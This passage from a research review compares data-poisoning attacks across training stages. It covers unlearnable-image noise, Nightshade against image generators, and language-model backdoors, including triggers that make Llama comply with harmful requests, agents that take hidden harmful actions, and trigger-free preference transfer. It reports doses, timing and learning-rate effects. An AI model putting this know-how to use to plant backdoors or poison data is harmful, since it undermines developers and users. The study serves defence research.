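| AR | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks helped the trainer much more than freezing the late ones, especially against AR. The first column's figures for the altered pictures are the same as those for training from scratch elsewhere in the paper. The paper describes this column only as training without frozen layers, which could also mean a fully trainable pretrained network. The study does not report that case, so its figures do not contradict Li and colleagues' 61.82% for EMN on such a network.

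The proposed explanation is that early pretrained layers filter out the noise. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is in broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, whereas the noise is relatively stronger in fine detail. Early layers that have learned from natural photographs respond mainly to the broad structure. To measure how much of the noise gets through, the paper uses

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

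where Φ(x) is a layer's output for the clean picture. In a network trained from scratch on the noisy pictures, this ratio grew from layer to layer. With frozen pretrained layers at the front, it stayed small, and in the first two blocks the outputs for clean and noisy pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

If this explanation is right, a better filter should weaken the noise further. The researchers tested this by attaching extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, forcing those layers to pick out features that help identify the object. Accuracy on EMN pictures rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% when the extra classifiers were given more weight.

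Li and colleagues also froze one block at a time and saw the same pattern. Freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy for several methods, with the largest gain for GUE, while freezing either of the last two lowered it. But their main results come from networks without frozen layers, which still resisted most of the noise. A filter therefore seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning at least partly, even though fine-tuning can change it.

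### How BAIT overrides the picture

Li and colleagues found that giving the older methods a pretrained surrogate helped REM, lowering accuracy on the pretrained network from 74.46% to 56.08%, but made almost no difference to EMN or TUE. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports that noise designed around particular pretrained weights could hold accuracy to 28% if the trainer started from those weights, but accuracy was 45% or more with other pretrained weights.

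BAIT changes the aim of the noise instead. It uses one pattern per class and solves a problem with two levels:

min over δ of the average of L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), yⱼ)

where θ minimises the average of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

In these formulas, xᵢ is a picture from class i, δᵢ is that class's pattern, and j is a different class. At the inner level, the surrogate trains on dog pictures that carry the dog pattern and the label "dog", as the trainer's network will later do. At the outer level, the poisoner puts the cat pattern on the dog pictures and adjusts it until the surrogate classifies them as cats, which means the pattern is strong enough to override the pictures' content.

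Solving both levels exactly would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues copy the surrogate, train the copy for one step and adjust the patterns based on how the copy responds. They then train the surrogate itself on the new patterns and repeat.

The wrong class j changes in three stages. For an image of a dog, it might first be cat, the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one. Next it is a random wrong class, and finally the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, such as truck. With the first stage alone, accuracy on the pretrained ResNet-18 was 23.68%. Adding the second lowered it to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%. In the full method, each stage also adds 30 passes through the data, so longer optimisation may account for some of the improvement.

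The poisoner uses the wrong classes only to design the patterns. In the published data, dogs carry the dog pattern, cats carry the cat pattern, and all the labels are correct. BAIT's pattern therefore points towards the label, and the network can lower its loss by learning the pattern and ignoring the picture. This makes BAIT redundant poison, in the sense used earlier, with a very strong shortcut. UPTON's class-wide edits instead point away from the label, towards another author.

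Knowing the trainer's pretrained weights seems to matter less for BAIT. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 22.83% accuracy with patterns designed on a random surrogate and 20.77% with patterns designed on a pretrained surrogate.

### Where BAIT falls short

The 14.40% is one of BAIT's best results. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained VGG-11 reached 22.14% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the four networks that Li and colleagues tested reached between 20.77% and 28.02%. They had clearly learned something, although they would have reached between 55.73% and 63.62% with clean training.

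Heavy compression removes most of the protection. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a trainer can apply it to every picture before training. BAIT withstood moderate compression, with accuracy at 17.12% for a quality setting of 50 and 27.48% for a setting of 20. At a setting of 10, accuracy jumped to 68.08%, about six points below the result for clean pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues point out that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer would still much prefer 68% accuracy to 14%.

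Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, resisted the older methods especially well. TUE left them with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and GUE with more than 80% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues attribute this to richer pretraining, but the change of architecture may also have contributed, since they designed the noise on a ResNet-18. BAIT lowered the transformers' accuracy much more than the older methods did.

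A small amount of clean data weakens BAIT more than any of the factors above. The next table shows the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy at different poison rates. The last column gives its accuracy after training on only the clean data.

| Poison rate | EMN | BAIT | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.58% | 83.06% | 83.13% |
| 50% | 83.04% | 81.11% | 80.02% |
| 90% | 77.28% | 71.88% | 67.57% |
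| 100% | 61.82% | 14.40% | – |

Replacing a tenth of the altered images with clean ones raised the network's accuracy under BAIT from 14.40% to 71.88%, slightly higher than it would have been without the altered images. As expected with redundant poison, a small share of clean data was enough to teach the network the real content.

### Poison that survives in a mixture

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make altered pictures harmful even among clean ones. Their method raises the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

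E[1 − max over c of p(y = c | x)]

Here p(y = c | x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class c. If 75% of the pictures that look like x are cats and 25% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of similar training pictures, then change the pictures within the usual limit to raise the estimated error. This moves pictures from different classes closer together. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

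They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the pictures altered. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding pictures with error-minimising noise raised this to 92.51%, so those pictures were still useful as training data. Adding pictures altered by the new method lowered accuracy to 69.68%, so the trainer would have done better to discard them.

The method's advantage over error-minimising noise was 23 points when half the pictures were altered, but Zhang and colleagues put its average advantage at 8%. When every picture was altered, their method did worse, leaving accuracy at 28.12%, compared with 20.50% for error-minimising noise.

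Zhang and colleagues prove the guarantee in their title only for the estimated Bayes error of the altered training data, which their procedure never lowers if the step size is small enough. The proof does not limit how well a network can do on clean test images. They also do not compare random and pretrained starting weights, so it is unclear whether a pretrained network would lose as much accuracy on the mixture.

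### ImageNet pretraining is not a warm start

None of the pretrained networks in these studies had learned its new task from clean pictures of the same dataset, so they were all cold starts. The distinction between cold and warm is less clear for CIFAR-10, because it overlaps with ImageNet, but it is much clearer for one particular person. A network pretrained on ImageNet may respond to the shapes and textures of a face, but it has not learned which face belongs to the activist. A company that has already trained a network on her clean, labelled photographs has a warm start, and the figures for pretrained networks don't measure how much that would protect the network against unlearnable images.

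The earlier calculations suggest that error-minimising noise would probably do little in a real warm start, where the network already recognises her, because the noise is redundant poison. BAIT works on pretrained networks, but it might fail here too, because its pattern also agrees with the label.

Li and colleagues' one measurement of old knowledge is consistent with this. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on clean CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 55.28 points, and fine-tuning it on BAIT pictures lowered it by 55.35. BAIT kept the network from learning the new task but removed about as much of the old one as ordinary training did. This is weak evidence, because ordinary training had already removed so much that little was left for BAIT to damage.

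Class-targeted poison might work better against old weights. If the noise misleads the company's network as it misleads the surrogate, the altered photographs will act as contradictory poison, like UPTON's class-wide texts. But the network's errors would make this poison easier to notice.

CIFAR-10 would be enough for a first test. A researcher could train a network on half of the images, without noise, and record its accuracy. They could then discard that half and continue training on the other half with each kind of noise. A copy that continued training on clean images would serve as the control.

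## Nightshade on new and existing image generators

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on one image generator that they trained from scratch (a cold start) and three that had already learned the targeted words from clean pictures (warm starts). The poison succeeded about equally often in both settings, but the settings also differed in how much clean data accompanied the poison.

### Changing what a generator draws for one word

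A text-to-image generator learns from pictures with captions. The ones in these tests are diffusion models. In training, the trainer adds random noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The loss is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where z is the noisy picture, t the stage of the noising, c the caption, ε the noise and ε̂ the network's prediction. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn what pictures with such captions look like. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the caption is left. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of generators, does all this on a compressed version of each picture.

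The simplest way to poison the word "dog" is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Anyone who checks the pairs will see the mismatch. Nightshade hides it by starting from a real photograph of a dog with a correct caption. It then uses a generator to make a picture of a cat, and changes the pixels of the dog photograph by solving

min over δ of Dist(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), with |δ| < p

Here x is the dog photograph, xₐ the generated cat, δ the change, p a limit on how visible the change may be, and F the part of the surrogate generator that turns pictures into features. A person still sees a dog, but the features are close to a cat's, so a generator that trains on the pair learns to connect the word "dog" with cats. For a generator that can already draw dogs, this is contradictory poison, like UPTON's class-wide texts.

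Nightshade's pairs are also more consistent than mislabelled photographs. Photographs of cats vary in pose, lighting and background, so their gradients partly cancel out. The generated cats all come from the same plain prompt, so the gradients from the poisoned pairs point in much the same direction.

The damage spreads to related words. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies, huskies and wolves. When Shan and colleagues poisoned many unrelated concepts in one generator, its pictures got worse for other prompts too.

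### Why a huge dataset doesn't protect a word

Poisoned pictures that target dogs only have to counteract the dog-related pictures in the training data. Most pictures in a dataset of hundreds of millions have nothing to do with dogs, so a few hundred poisoned ones can have an effect despite being a negligible share of the total.

Shan and colleagues counted how often captions mention different concepts in LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures from the web. More than 92% of the concepts were each named in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. Even when the count included captions that concern a concept without naming it, as a caption about a puppy concerns dogs, over 92% of concepts were each relevant to less than 0.2% of the pictures.

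### Success rates in the two settings

For the cold start, the researchers trained a generator called LD-CC on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a smaller web collection. For the warm start, they continued training Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd on new pairs from LAION. The attacks targeted 121 objects and art styles. The table gives success rates, measured by CLIP, for the simple poison with wrong captions and for Nightshade.

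| | Trained from scratch | Existing generators |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs learned beforehand | none | about 600 million or more |
| Clean pairs in the poisoned training | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Average clean examples of a concept | 2,260, in the same training | 986,000, learned beforehand |
| Simple poison, 500 pairs | 77% | – |
| Simple poison, 750 pairs | – | 85% |
| Simple poison, 1,000 pairs | 92% | over 90% |
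| Nightshade, 50 pairs | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Nightshade, 200 pairs | over 84% | over 84% |

Poisoning with 1,000 simple pairs or 200 Nightshade pairs worked about as well against the existing generators as against the new one. Shan and colleagues nevertheless regard the existing generators as harder to poison, because they have learned each concept from over 400 times as many clean examples.

Earlier clean training may still give some protection, because the new and existing generators also differ in other ways. They vary in size and design, and their training data come from different collections. The existing generators were also trained on the poison mixed with only a tenth as many clean pairs. If the paper's appendix is right that this new clean data had 50,000 pairs, the fraction was a twentieth.

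The difference is larger when we count only the pairs about the poisoned concept. If a concept is as common in the new LAION pairs as in the 600 million old ones, 100,000 new pairs include about 160 clean examples of it. Adding 200 poisoned pairs means that about 55% of the new pairs about that concept are poisoned. In the new generator's training data, the same 200 pairs are mixed with 2,260 clean ones, so the poisoned share is about 8%.

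The existing generators were trained on a much higher concentration of poison than the new ones and did about as badly. Their earlier training may have given them some resistance that the higher concentration cancelled out. A fairer test would train two copies of one generator design on the same mixture of clean and poisoned data, one starting from random weights and the other after clean training.

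In the earlier calculation with contradictory poison, the starting weights made no difference if training went on long enough. But the model there ended up following the more common rule, whereas here it followed the poison at a poisoning rate of 8%. Nightshade's pairs are more consistent than the clean ones, which probably gives each of them more influence. The measure is also lenient, since a garbled animal can count as a success even if it looks nothing like a cat.

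### Clean examples during and after poisoning

Shan and colleagues also tested LD-CC with different numbers of clean pairs about the poisoned concept and related concepts. The number of poisoned pairs needed for a successful attack grew in proportion, averaging about 2% of the clean data for the poisoned concept. An attack on a concept with 2,260 clean pairs would therefore need about 45 poisoned pairs.

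The 2% figure does not apply to clean data that a generator was trained on earlier but no longer trains on. For the existing generators, 2% of 986,000 would be nearly 20,000 pairs, but 200 were enough. A clean picture of a dog therefore seems to protect the word "dog" much better if it is in the current training data than if the generator was trained on it a year ago. A company could mix old clean pictures of common concepts into every update of its generator, although the paper does not test this.

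The researchers also took a Stable Diffusion 2 model that 500 poisoned pairs had corrupted and trained it further on random clean pairs from LAION. After 200,000 clean pairs, the attack's success rate was still 84%.

Random pairs are a weak remedy for one damaged word, however, because only about 330 of the 200,000 would concern the poisoned concept, by the same estimate as before. The result shows that a trainer can't count on routine updates to repair the damage. It doesn't cover the case where the trainer knows which word is affected and adds several thousand clean pictures of it.

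### Later generators and automatic captions

All four generators in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and trainers now prepare their data differently. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 13 generators. Since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every one with documented training data has used a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to write captions.

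Recaptioning defeats the simple poison, because the captioning model replaces the false caption on a cat image with a correct one. It doesn't stop Nightshade, whose captions are already correct. The rows for simple poison in the table above therefore describe an attack that would now mostly fail on both new and existing generators.

Nightshade has a different weakness in that it needs a surrogate whose features resemble those of the trainer's generator. Shan and colleagues reported success rates above 70% for every pairing of their four generators. But Wu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, expect such poison to have little effect on models other than the one it was made for. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Nightshade on existing generators and found it competitive with the other methods tested when it targeted few concepts, but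 inconsistent across datasets and with larger numbers of concepts.

Wu and colleagues target the captioning model instead. For example, they alter a picture of sunflowers so that the model describes a cow. The generator then trains on sunflowers with a caption about a cow, as it would with the simple poison, but the trainer's own software has written the false caption. The alteration doesn't have to match the generator's features.

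The Nightshade paper tested this poison on 25 concepts at once, again in both the cold-start and warm-start settings. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's training details.

| Generator | Starting weights | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per concept | Success rate | Poison rate | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | random | about 500,000 | 500 | 97% | 2.5% | 5 |
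| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | pretrained | 12,500 | 125 | 95% | 25% | 102 |
| SDXL | pretrained | 12,500 | 125 | 94% | 25% | 51 |
| FLUX | pretrained | 12,500 | 125 | 99% | 25% | 26 |

FLUX, released in August 2024, is the newest and by far the largest of these generators, and it was the least resistant to Nightshade. This is some evidence against the hope that larger generators with more pretraining will withstand poisoning.

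However, this experiment has the same problem as the first one when used to compare starting states. The pretrained generators trained on data with ten times the poison rate of the new generator's data. They also repeated their data many more times, because every generator trained for 5,000 steps and their dataset was smaller. Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on poisoned pairs for each concept about 12,800 times in total, compared with about 2,560 times for the new generator.

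The datasets and captioning models differed too. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the same picture collection and captioning model as the new generator, the success rate was 92%, five points lower than for the new generator. They trained only one generator from scratch, since each attempt took ten days, and they measured success on ten pictures per concept. The five-point gap could easily come from something other than the starting weights.

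A smaller dose still harmed an existing generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The rate rose from 9% without poison to 58% with 25 poisoned pairs per concept and 82% with 50.

An existing generator can at least help the trainer find the poison. The mislabelled pairs had a higher loss than ordinary pairs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, as expected when new data contradict what a model has learned. Wu and colleagues found that filtering out high-loss pairs removed 45% of the poison and 5% of the clean data. But that leaves about 69 of every 125 poisoned pairs, and in their tests 50 were enough for the attack to succeed 82% of the time. The clean pairs the filter discards are also likely to be the unusual ones, which a trainer may want most.

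Using CLIP to check whether each caption fit its picture worked much better at first. It caught all the poison, again with a loss of 5% of the clean data. After the researchers redesigned the alterations to fool CLIP as well, the check caught only 6% of the poison. Compressing the images as JPEGs before captioning cut the attack's success rate to 4%, but the redesigned poison brought it back to 94%.

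### Removing the alterations before training

A trainer may be able to remove the alterations from the pictures, and then it would not matter whether the model starts from old or new weights. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this for Nightshade and for Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. They ran the public tools themselves to get examples of the alterations, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with face-protection tools.

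LightShed trains a network on such examples to pick out the alteration and ignore what the picture shows. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, the network estimates the alteration δ̂ and subtracts it:

x_clean = x − δ̂

The method also scores each picture on how likely it is to be poisoned. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any clean ones. At that rate, about one poisoned picture in 5,000 gets through, so someone who publishes 500 poisoned pictures would usually have none left in the training data. The attack needs at least 50.

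These figures apply to the version of Nightshade that existed when the researchers trained their detector. A new version with different alterations might evade the detector for a while, but it would be too late to protect pictures that companies already have, as with photographs of faces. According to LightShed's project page, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total.

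Removing the protection may not require specialised tools. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction to remove the noise. This worked against six kinds of protection. For pictures protected with Mist, another tool for protecting artists' styles, people preferred the results to LightShed's. Newer and larger models generally removed more of the noise.

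Nightshade was not among the six, so the method's effectiveness against it is unknown. The method resembles an older one that Wu and colleagues tried on their own poison. The older method nearly eliminated the false captions, but it blurred the pictures so much that the trainer would have had to discard over a quarter of the data. It also took 26 days to clean 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor. Pleimling and colleagues report much better picture quality, but a trainer with hundreds of millions of pictures would still have to process all of them or find the poisoned ones first.

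If cleaning works, it protects both new and existing generators, because the poison never reaches the weights. Cleaning may be easier for companies that already have a good generator, such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. These are the kind of generator Nightshade was built to poison, but they learned from earlier training on clean pictures what pictures normally look like, and a trainer can use this to clean new data before training the model on it.

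## Backdoors added at different points in language-model training

Nightshade has to overturn what an image generator has already learned, but a backdoor in a language model may not have to. Its trigger is usually a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so clean training doesn't teach the model a response that conflicts with the one the poisoner wants. If this hypothesis is right, a poisoner should need about the same amount of poison late in training as early on.

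### A weight that clean text never changes

We can adapt the earlier two-weight calculation to a backdoor by replacing the shortcut with a trigger t, which is 1 in texts that contain it and 0 in all others. The model computes

f = w₁s + w₂t

and each gradient step changes w₂ in proportion to t. Clean texts have t = 0, so w₂ is still 0 after any amount of clean training.

With a step size of 0.1, training on about 1,500 clean texts raises the style weight w₁ from 0 to 5, and training on 150,000 raises it to about 9.6. The poisoner then adds triggered texts in the activist's style under the columnist's name. If enough clean text stays in the training data to keep w₁ where it was, it takes about 160 poisoned texts for the first model to attribute triggered texts to the columnist with 90% confidence, and about 210 for the second. A hundred times as much clean training therefore raises the amount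 of poison needed by only about 30%. The increase is small because confidence in the old rule grows with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, and because training changes the weights more when the model is confidently wrong.

Spreading the poisoned texts more thinly also makes no difference, because the clean texts between them don't change w₂. The calculation therefore predicts that the number of poisoned texts matters much more than the poison rate. This prediction may fail in a real network, where clean text also changes the weights that process the trigger.

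Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron, with and without the ability to learn a new feature from its data. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when the poisoner alters a share π of one class. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the features are fixed, but only as π^(−1/4) if the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Diluting the same poison with 20 times as much clean data would therefore require a trigger 4.5 times as strong with fixed features and 2.1 times as strong with a learned one. They offer this as a mechanism consistent with attacks needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples, though dilution still makes the attack somewhat harder in their model.

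Other theoretical work relies on the same gap in the clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes an earlier proof that a poisoner can backdoor a linear classifier when the clean inputs occupy only part of the input space. The trigger can then use a direction that no clean example uses, as t does above.

### 250 documents at every size

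Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from random weights, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. To plant the backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each combination three times.

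At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to add the backdoor, but 100 were not. With 250 or 500, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 by the end of training, far above the threshold of 50. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of text, but only 0.00016% for the largest model. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

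The larger models also trained on more clean text, so comparing models of different sizes doesn't separate the two effects. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned data. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text avoid this problem by varying the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. Attack success was similar in those runs too.

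Dilution with clean text weakens memorisation more than it weakens backdoors. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the same insertions less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. Clean text contains almost nothing about either an invented person or a backdoor trigger, so rarity alone can't explain why dilution has so little effect on backdoors.

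The results may differ because all 250 poisoned documents teach one simple rule, whereas each biography contains separate details that the model must keep apart. The studies also used different measures. A backdoor could become somewhat weaker and still clear a threshold of 50, while Wei and colleagues measured gradual changes in how well models remembered the text.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its halfway point. At poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, which would make 50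 examples in one step less effective than 50 examples spread over 50 steps.

### One model at three points in its training

The from-scratch runs included poison throughout training, so they can't show whether late poison works as well as early poison. Souly and colleagues tested this more directly with Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches. They trained each checkpoint on ten batches of only poisoned examples, using the low learning rate (the step size η) that the original run had reached at batch 142,000 for all three.

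All three copies reached a high attack success rate after about four poisoned batches. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, with no visible protective effect. When the researchers used each checkpoint's original learning rate instead, the attack again took roughly the same number of batches to succeed. The results at batch 35,000 were noisier because the learning rate was higher there.

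This is good evidence that a lot more clean training doesn't make this backdoor much harder to plant. But the test compares a warm start with warmer ones, because by batch 35,000 Pythia had already processed about 73 billion tokens and normally continued English text in English. Testing a cold start would require random weights or a much earlier checkpoint.

The measurement is also coarse. Each batch contains 1,024 examples, so four batches contain about 4,100, far more than the 250 documents in the other experiment. If one checkpoint had needed 200 more poisoned examples than another, the results might not have shown it.

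The models still wrote English without the trigger, but they became somewhat more likely to switch language after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. The fully poisoned batches may have given them too few examples to learn exactly which phrase mattered.

### Counts and harder behaviours in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning begins with a model that has already been pretrained. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. The training data contained harmless instructions, along with equal numbers of harmful requests that included the trigger and received a compliant answer and harmful requests that lacked it and received a refusal. When they shuffled all the examples together, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples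 the attack needed.

They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they fine-tuned over the internet. The language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted the success rate with

(2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the k needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well, so it is safer to use it as a summary of the tested range than as a law.

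Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action without mentioning it. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data.

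In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted another agent backdoor during pretraining and measured it after clean post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an agent. At a poison rate of 0.1%, their smallest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of triggered requests, and their largest did so for 93%. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so models with the same poison rate also saw the same amount of poison. The results therefore can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

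### Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

In other Llama runs, Souly and colleagues put all the harmful requests, poisoned and clean, either before or after the harmless instructions. The learning rate stayed constant, so the main difference between the runs was this order. Twenty poisoned examples produced a working backdoor when they came at the start, but not at the end. With 100 or more, putting them at the end worked very well.

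The same paper also describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective. The two statements seem contradictory, but they probably refer to different numbers of poisoned examples. With 20, poison at the start leaves a partial backdoor that later clean training doesn't fully remove, while poison at the end fails to plant one. With 100 or more, poison at the end has a high success rate, while clean training has weakened the backdoor planted at the start, so early poison looks ineffective next to late poison or poison spread throughout training. Souly and colleagues tested fewer different amounts of poison at the start and end than in shuffled data, so the exact number at which late poison becomes more effective than early poison is uncertain.

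Spreading the poison evenly worked best, which may be because it put the poison in more gradient steps. When 20 poisoned requests and 20 matching refusals are grouped together, they take only two steps at a batch size of 32. When they are scattered among 10,000 examples, the 20 poisoned requests fall in nearly 20 separate steps. But the number of steps can't explain why 20 examples worked better at the start than at the end, because they were equally concentrated in both cases.

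Souly and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of the training data as well as its contents. They have no good explanation for it, but they guess that the harmless instructions somehow move the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. In support of this, a backdoor added late took fewer poisoned examples when the whole dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000.

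This counts against the simple hypothesis. The harmless instructions contain neither the trigger nor a harmful request, but training on them first still made the backdoor harder to plant. The warm-start penalty that Ash and Adams found with clean data could be part of the reason, though their experiments used image classifiers and much longer training.

The result is compatible with the checkpoint experiment, which would have missed an effect of this size because the difference between 20 and 100 poisoned examples is less than a tenth of a single Pythia batch. Earlier clean training might therefore protect a model against a very small number of poisoned examples but make no practical difference against several thousand.

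Both orders were also warm starts in one respect, because Meta had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests. When the poisoned data came last, it followed additional training on harmless instructions, not additional refusal training. A fuller test would vary the amount of refusal training before the poisoning.

### When late poison meets a low learning rate

Most language-model training uses a learning rate that falls over time, so poison added late comes after more clean training and also when gradient steps are smaller. If late poison fails to install a backdoor, either could be the reason.

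In the same Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues replaced the constant learning rate with one that fell linearly. Shuffled poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective. Suppose the last 200 examples in a dataset of 10,000 are 100 poisoned requests and 100 refusals. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over those 200 examples, so the model hardly learns from the poison.

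They also varied the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo through a multiplier in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the multiplier fell from 16 to 1. In the earlier test, a hundredfold change in dataset size had a smaller effect.

Experiments without poison show that the learning rate can even reverse which order works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) continued training a model on a mixture of web text and mathematics after it had learned from 200 billion tokens of general web text. All runs used the same total amount of mathematics, but some introduced it earlier and others saved it for the end. Introducing it earlier gave better results on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but saving all of it for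 the end worked best when the learning rate was constant.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula for how much the update from step i contributes to the final weights. It applies to AdamW, the most common training method for language models:

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, T is the last step, and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay has fewer steps to shrink a late update, but the update starts out smaller if the learning rate has fallen. Early updates can also become less useful as the rest of the network keeps changing, which the formula leaves out.

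In one experiment, Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training and tried placing a block of computer code at ten different points. The best place was before the cut, even though the loss on new text kept falling afterwards. The same probably applies to poisoned data, so the best time to poison such a model may be fairly late in training but before the learning rate becomes very small.

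The main Pythia test used a fixed learning rate, which is the right choice for isolating the effect of earlier clean training but doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary training run, where the learning rate changes along with the timing of the poison. The Pythia runs with the original learning rates are closer to ordinary training, and they needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches. But filling whole batches with poison is a very large dose, and may succeed at learning rates where a few scattered examples would fail.

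### A preference without a trigger

The number of poisoned examples doesn't determine the success of every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion by fine-tuning them on short answers to everyday questions, written by another model with that preference. The researchers had removed answers that referred to the preferred subject, but the new models still named it more often when asked about their favourites. Unlike a backdoor, this preference was always active.

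To distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned answers from the effect of their proportion, the researchers made fine-tuning sets for Google's Gemma-3 with different mixtures of poisoned and clean answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so doubling the number of poisoned answers made no difference when their proportion stayed the same.

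A comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post by the same researchers, suggests why. Poison without a trigger is meant to change how the model answers in general, so every clean example of a normal answer counteracts it. Clean text without the trigger doesn't counteract a backdoor, because the model can answer normally there and still give the planted response when the trigger appears.

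The two-weight calculations lead to the same conclusion. When the poison contradicted the clean texts and had no trigger, the style weight settled at ln((1 − r)/r), which depends on the poison rate r and not on the number of texts. With a trigger, the model can fit both the clean and the poisoned texts. The poison rate affects how often w₂ changes, but not the value of w₂ that best fits the triggered texts.

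Another result from Draganov and colleagues fits this account. They mixed poisoned answers to open-ended questions with answers to questions that leave little room for choice, such as arithmetic. The attack worked better when they also poisoned the second group than when they left it clean. Clean answers may have counteracted the poisoning, as the comment suggests, though the poisoned answers to narrow questions may also have conveyed a little of the preference.

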